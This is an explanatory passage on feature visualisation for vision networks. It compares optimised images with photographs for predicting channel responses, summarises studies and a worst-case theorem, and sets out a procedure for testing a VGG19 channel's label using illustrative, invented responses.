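The researchers made optimised images for seven networks, and in all seven these were less helpful than photographs. They left out the two vision transformers because they had no method they trusted for making the images. More accurate classifiers also tended to have less helpful optimised images. Among the ResNet-50s, the version trained to resist adversarial examples had the most helpful optimised images. These were significantly more helpful than the ordinary ResNet-50's, but still much less helpful than photographs.

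Weak optimisation cannot easily explain the low scores. For each unit, the researchers ran at least 2,500 steps and confirmed that the images activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph in the dataset. However, they used the largest diversity term that still met this condition. A diversity term can add unrelated objects, so the images may have been harder to interpret than necessary.

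The test became much harder when the photographs were less extreme. For two versions of ResNet-50, the researchers drew the test photographs from the 99th percentile of a unit's responses instead of the very top. A photograph at that level is still an unusually strong example, since only about 13,000 of ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs activate the unit more strongly, but accuracy with optimised images fell almost to chance. Accuracy with reference photographs also dropped sharply, and fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

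For labelling a channel, this result matters more than the comparison between the two kinds of image. Participants could use the reference images reliably only for the most extreme photographs, whereas a label such as "feathers" seems to apply to all photographs. The distribution of responses had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, so there was no sign that the strongest photographs belonged to a separate group.

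### The case for optimised images

These experiments measure how well people predict responses to ImageNet photographs after briefly viewing reference images. Researchers also use optimised images for other purposes, some of which are impossible with a fixed set of photographs. *Feature Visualization* points out that optimisation can show how an image would have to change to activate a second neuron as well, or how a feature develops during training.

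An optimised image can also suggest explanations that a person would not get from photographs. If it shows feathers without a beak, for example, a researcher has a reason to test feathers on their own. Even if these explanations are often wrong, the image may be useful if later tests catch the mistakes. The experiments don't measure how many good explanations optimised images suggest, because participants only chose between two pictures.

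Photographs can also omit informative cases. If every feathered thing in a dataset is a bird, no selection from it can show how the channel responds to a feather duster. The tests use photographs from the same dataset, so they can't check predictions about unusual inputs like this one.

The results may also depend on the method and the objective, since all three studies maximised channel means with the approach from *Feature Visualization*. Images for single units or from newer methods might do better, and none of the studies included a VGG network. These limitations are reasons for further tests, but on the evidence so far, photographs are the better choice for someone who can look at only one kind of image to predict a channel's response to ordinary photographs.

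### Comparing responses in earlier layers

An optimised image and a photograph can both activate a unit strongly while activating earlier layers very differently. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, looked for such differences in GoogLeNet, using its class outputs because their correct interpretation is known in advance. If an optimised image for "cat" shows what makes the network recognise cats, it should activate many of the same earlier units as a photograph of a cat.

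For each layer, they ranked the responses to one image by strength, did the same for a second image, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. They made three comparisons: photographs of the same class with each other, photographs of different classes, and optimised images with photographs of their class. With *r* for the average correlation in each comparison, the score is

$$s = \frac{r_{\text{optimised}} - r_{\text{different}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{different}}} .$$

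For example, if the correlation is 0.5 between photographs of the same class, 0.3 between photographs of different classes, and 0.34 between optimised images and photographs of their class, the score is (0.34 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3) = 0.2. A score of 1 means that optimised images resemble photographs of their class as much as those photographs resemble each other, and a score of 0 means that they resemble those photographs no more than photographs of another class do.

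Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the score was close to 0, meaning that an optimised image of a cat was about as similar to a cat photograph as a pizza photograph was. The score rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the optimised images do not explain how the network processes photographs.

That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports, because the correlation covers a whole layer, including responses to the background. Photographs of cats often share sofas and carpets, so an image that isolates the cat would score lower even if it showed the cat accurately. But missing backgrounds probably don't explain scores near 0. *Feature Visualization* describes some of these layers as responding to parts of objects, and in those layers an accurate picture of a cat should resemble a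 photograph of a cat more than a photograph of a pizza does.

The test covered class outputs in one network, so it doesn't directly show what happens for a channel in the middle of VGG19. A similar check for block4_conv1 could use the photographs that activate the channel most strongly instead of photographs from a class. To make the images comparable, the check would crop each one to the 68-pixel patch around its strongest response and record the average response of every channel in blocks 1 to 3. The score would compare three correlations: between strong patches, between strong and random patches, and between optimised and strong patches.

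A high score would not prove that the image is right, since two images can produce similar responses for different reasons. Geirhos and colleagues therefore treat the check only as a way to detect bad methods. They recommend using optimised images to explore a network, not to confirm a claim about it, and always combining them with other evidence such as dataset examples.

Someone with access to a network can alter it so that its optimised images are misleading while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes.

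### What a maximum can guarantee

Even a perfect optimised image shows only where a channel's response is highest. Geirhos and colleagues examined mathematically what this reveals about other inputs. They assume that every colour value lies between 0 and 1 and that the response has a limited range. They also assume that the viewer knows exactly which images produce the highest and lowest responses, and the values of those responses, which is more than gradient ascent provides in practice. The viewer may then use any rule to predict the response to a new image.

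The proof uses two functions of *x*, the strength of a pattern from 0 to 1. One unit responds with max(0, 2*x* − 1), which stays at 0 until the pattern reaches half strength. The other responds with min(1, 2*x*), which reaches its maximum at half strength and stays there.

| Strength of the pattern | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Second unit | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

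Both units' responses range from 0 to 1, and a viewer could receive the same two images for each. At half strength, however, one unit's response is 0 and the other's is 1. Any prediction the viewer makes there from the images will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the units, so always predicting 0.5 would be no worse.

The general result has the same form. For any prediction rule and any function *f*, there is another function *f*′ with the same highest and lowest points for which

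$$\max_{\mathbf{x}} |f'(\mathbf{x}) - \text{prediction}(\mathbf{x})| \ge \frac{f'_{\max} - f'_{\min}}{2} .$$

The viewer cannot even be sure whether a new response is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Knowing that the function is a neural network, or that it is piecewise affine like the responses in VGG19, doesn't help. Exact prediction is guaranteed only for very simple functions, such as a constant or a straight line with a single input.

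Different weighted sums of two pixels can have the same minimising and maximising images. Both 0.9*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂ and 0.1*x*₁ + 0.9*x*₂ reach their minimum of 0 when both pixels are black and their maximum of 1 when both are white, but for a white pixel followed by a black one, they give 0.9 and 0.1. Clamping pixel values also loses information about the relative sizes of the weights in a first-layer filter. Geirhos and colleagues note that a regulariser can remove the ambiguity for such functions, as a norm limit does for the filter.

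The theorem concerns worst-case guarantees. It shows that a misleading function exists, but not how often training produces one. In the experiments, participants with optimised images did better than chance, so on average the images carry some information about ordinary photographs. The theorem, however, rules out inferring a reliable description of the channel from the image alone.

The photographs that activate a channel most strongly have the same limitation. According to Geirhos and colleagues, two simple functions can share their five or ten highest points and still differ greatly near them. Replacing an optimised image with nine such photographs therefore doesn't solve the problem, and a viewer also needs examples from the rest of the channel's activation range.

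### An optimised image that outdoes a face photograph

Bladon and Bent (2026) show in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* how far an optimised image can go beyond ordinary photographs. They used a different kind of network, TRIBE v2, which takes the responses of a video network and predicts what a brain scanner would record across the surface of the brain. The regions it covers include the fusiform face area, which responds more to faces than to other objects.

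Bladon and Bent maximised the predicted activity of this region minus the average prediction for the rest of the cortex. They searched over a greyscale image in Fourier coordinates for 3,000 steps, with a mild penalty on the strength of the waves. The images contained parts of faces, such as eyes, noses and jawlines. The model predicted the following activity for the region, on a scale where 0 is the average:

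| Image | Predicted activity |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimised image | 0.339 |

The optimised image drove the predicted region about four times as strongly as the photograph. Bladon and Bent describe it as an adversarial super-stimulus, which exploits the model's response patterns more effectively than a natural image can. The stronger response therefore does not mean that the image is four times as face-like as a real face. A colour version reached 0.343, but a layer of fine texture over the face probably accounted for part of that score.

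The ratio is rough because the comparison used a single photograph. The strongest of several thousand face photographs might have come much closer. The responses are also a model's predictions, and nobody showed the images to people in a scanner. Still, the study illustrates that an image can have the right content and yet produce a response far outside the range produced by the photographs it is supposed to explain.

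A high response also didn't guarantee a clear picture. Among five runs for the face region, the one with the highest activity was not clearly the most face-like. Bladon and Bent recommend choosing a representative image by eye from several runs. That makes a figure easier to understand, but it also selects for what the viewer expects to see, so showing all the runs is safer.

### A checking procedure

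The experiments suggest a way to check the reading of a single channel. The following procedure uses a channel in block4_conv1 of VGG19 whose optimised image seems to show feathers. The group sizes are suggestions, and the responses are invented.

The prediction should be written down before anyone looks at the test photographs, and it should be specific enough to fail. "Responds to feathers of any colour, and not to beaks or sky" is testable, while "responds to bird-like textures" would fit almost any result. It helps to add at least one rival explanation, such as fine parallel lines, and a test image for which the two predict different results, such as a comb, which has parallel lines but no feathers.

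**2. Measure the responses to photographs.** Ten thousand photographs are enough, provided none were used to form the prediction. The program should use the correct preprocessing and record both the channel mean and the highest response at any position, because the two can rank photographs differently. Suppose the channel has 1,024 positions on a 256×256 image. A small bird that produces a response of 6 at 100 positions and 0 elsewhere has a channel mean of 0.59, while a texture that produces a response of 1 at every position has a mean of 1. The highest response is usually the better measure for a small pattern, and the mean for a texture.

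**3. Test strong, middling and weak examples.** As *Feature Visualization* points out, a dataset makes it possible to look across the whole range of responses, which a single optimised image does not. With the photographs sorted from strongest to weakest, one could take 20 from each of these places:

| Position in the ranking | What the group tests |
|---|---|
| 1–20 | Whether the label fits the peak |
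| Around 100 | Whether it still works at the 99th percentile |
| Around 1,000 | Whether it covers moderate responses |
| Around 5,000 | Whether typical photographs lack the feature |
| Last 20 | Whether the feature is absent where the response is lowest |

Another person then receives the written prediction and 50 pairs of photographs, without the channel's responses. The photographs in each pair come from different groups, and the person picks the one they expect to produce the stronger response. Someone guessing would get 25 pairs right on average, and would get at least 33 right less than 2% of the time. The results should be reported separately for each combination of groups, because success on easy pairs from the two extremes can hide failure on pairs from the middle groups. Giving a second judge nine photographs that activate the channel strongly, instead of the prediction, would show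 whether the optimised image added anything.

Editing photographs can test whether a supposed feature causes the channel's response. If the feature is feathers, removing them from a photograph should lower the response, and adding them to something else should raise it. Each edit needs a control edit of about the same size, since any edit can change the response by adding edges or unusual colours.

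| Version of the photograph | Highest response |
|---|---|
| Original bird | 6.0 |
| Feathers smoothed to a plain surface of the same colour | 1.5 |
| Beak painted over | 5.8 |
| Patch of background smoothed | 5.9 |
| Mug without feathers | 0.4 |
| Same mug with a feather texture | 4.9 |

Smoothing the feathers lowers the response by 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the control. Together with the mug result, this supports the reading that the channel responds to feathers rather than to beaks or whole birds. It doesn't rule out a response to parallel lines, because smoothing removes those too. Drawing plain parallel lines on the mug would help separate the two explanations.

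The best way to measure an edit's effect is to compare the responses at the affected positions before and after the edit. In block4_conv1, an edit 20 pixels wide can affect only about 120 of a channel's 1,024 units in a 256×256 image, so even a large local change may barely move the channel mean. The highest response can also stay the same if another part of the photograph contains a second copy of the pattern.

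**5. Record the failures.** A failed prediction often shows how to improve the label:

| Failure | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Strong photographs lack the feature | The label is too narrow, or the channel mixes several ideas |
| Photographs with the feature respond weakly | Colour, size, angle or surroundings also matter |
| The label works at the top but not in the middle | It describes only the channel's most extreme responses |
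| Removing the feature has no more effect than the control edit | The feature merely accompanies the cause |

The revised label needs to be tested on new photographs, because the old ones were used to revise it. The record should include the original prediction, every photograph that contradicted it, the settings for the optimised image and the number of channels tried. If someone tests 20 channels and reports only the three whose labels passed, readers can't tell that the method failed for the other 17.
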